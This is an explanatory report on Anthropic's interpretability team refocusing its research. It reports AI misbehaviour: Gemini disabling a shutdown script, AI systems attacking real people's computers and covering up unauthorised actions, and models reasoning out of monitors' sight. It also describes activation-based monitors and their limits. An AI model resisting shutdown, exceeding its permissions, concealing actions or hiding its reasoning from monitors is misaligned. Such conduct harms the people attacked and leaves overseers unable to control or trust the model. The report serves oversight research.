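In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original aim of breaking a network down into interpretable parts and describing how they produce its behaviour. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has turned out to be hard to reach. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to study how models think.

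Developers use feature discovery on frontier models partly because the models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, developers who read the text will miss more of it. In 2025, reading the text was often enough. It revealed why Gemini disabled its shutdown script and first drew attention to evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5.

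Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked the computers of real people and organisations or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking and what in its situation led to the behaviour. As with the replies in Russian, the behaviour is known but the cause is not. An unsupervised method can suggest possible causes, which investigators can then test one at a time.

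The team has had more success with translating activations into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. Unlike probes for a known kind of misuse, these monitors are meant to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. The published NLAs take so much compute that a monitor using them could cover only a small sample of a model's activations. Lindsey says that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Developers still depend mostly on a model's outputs and written reasoning, though Lindsey expects these to become less revealing.
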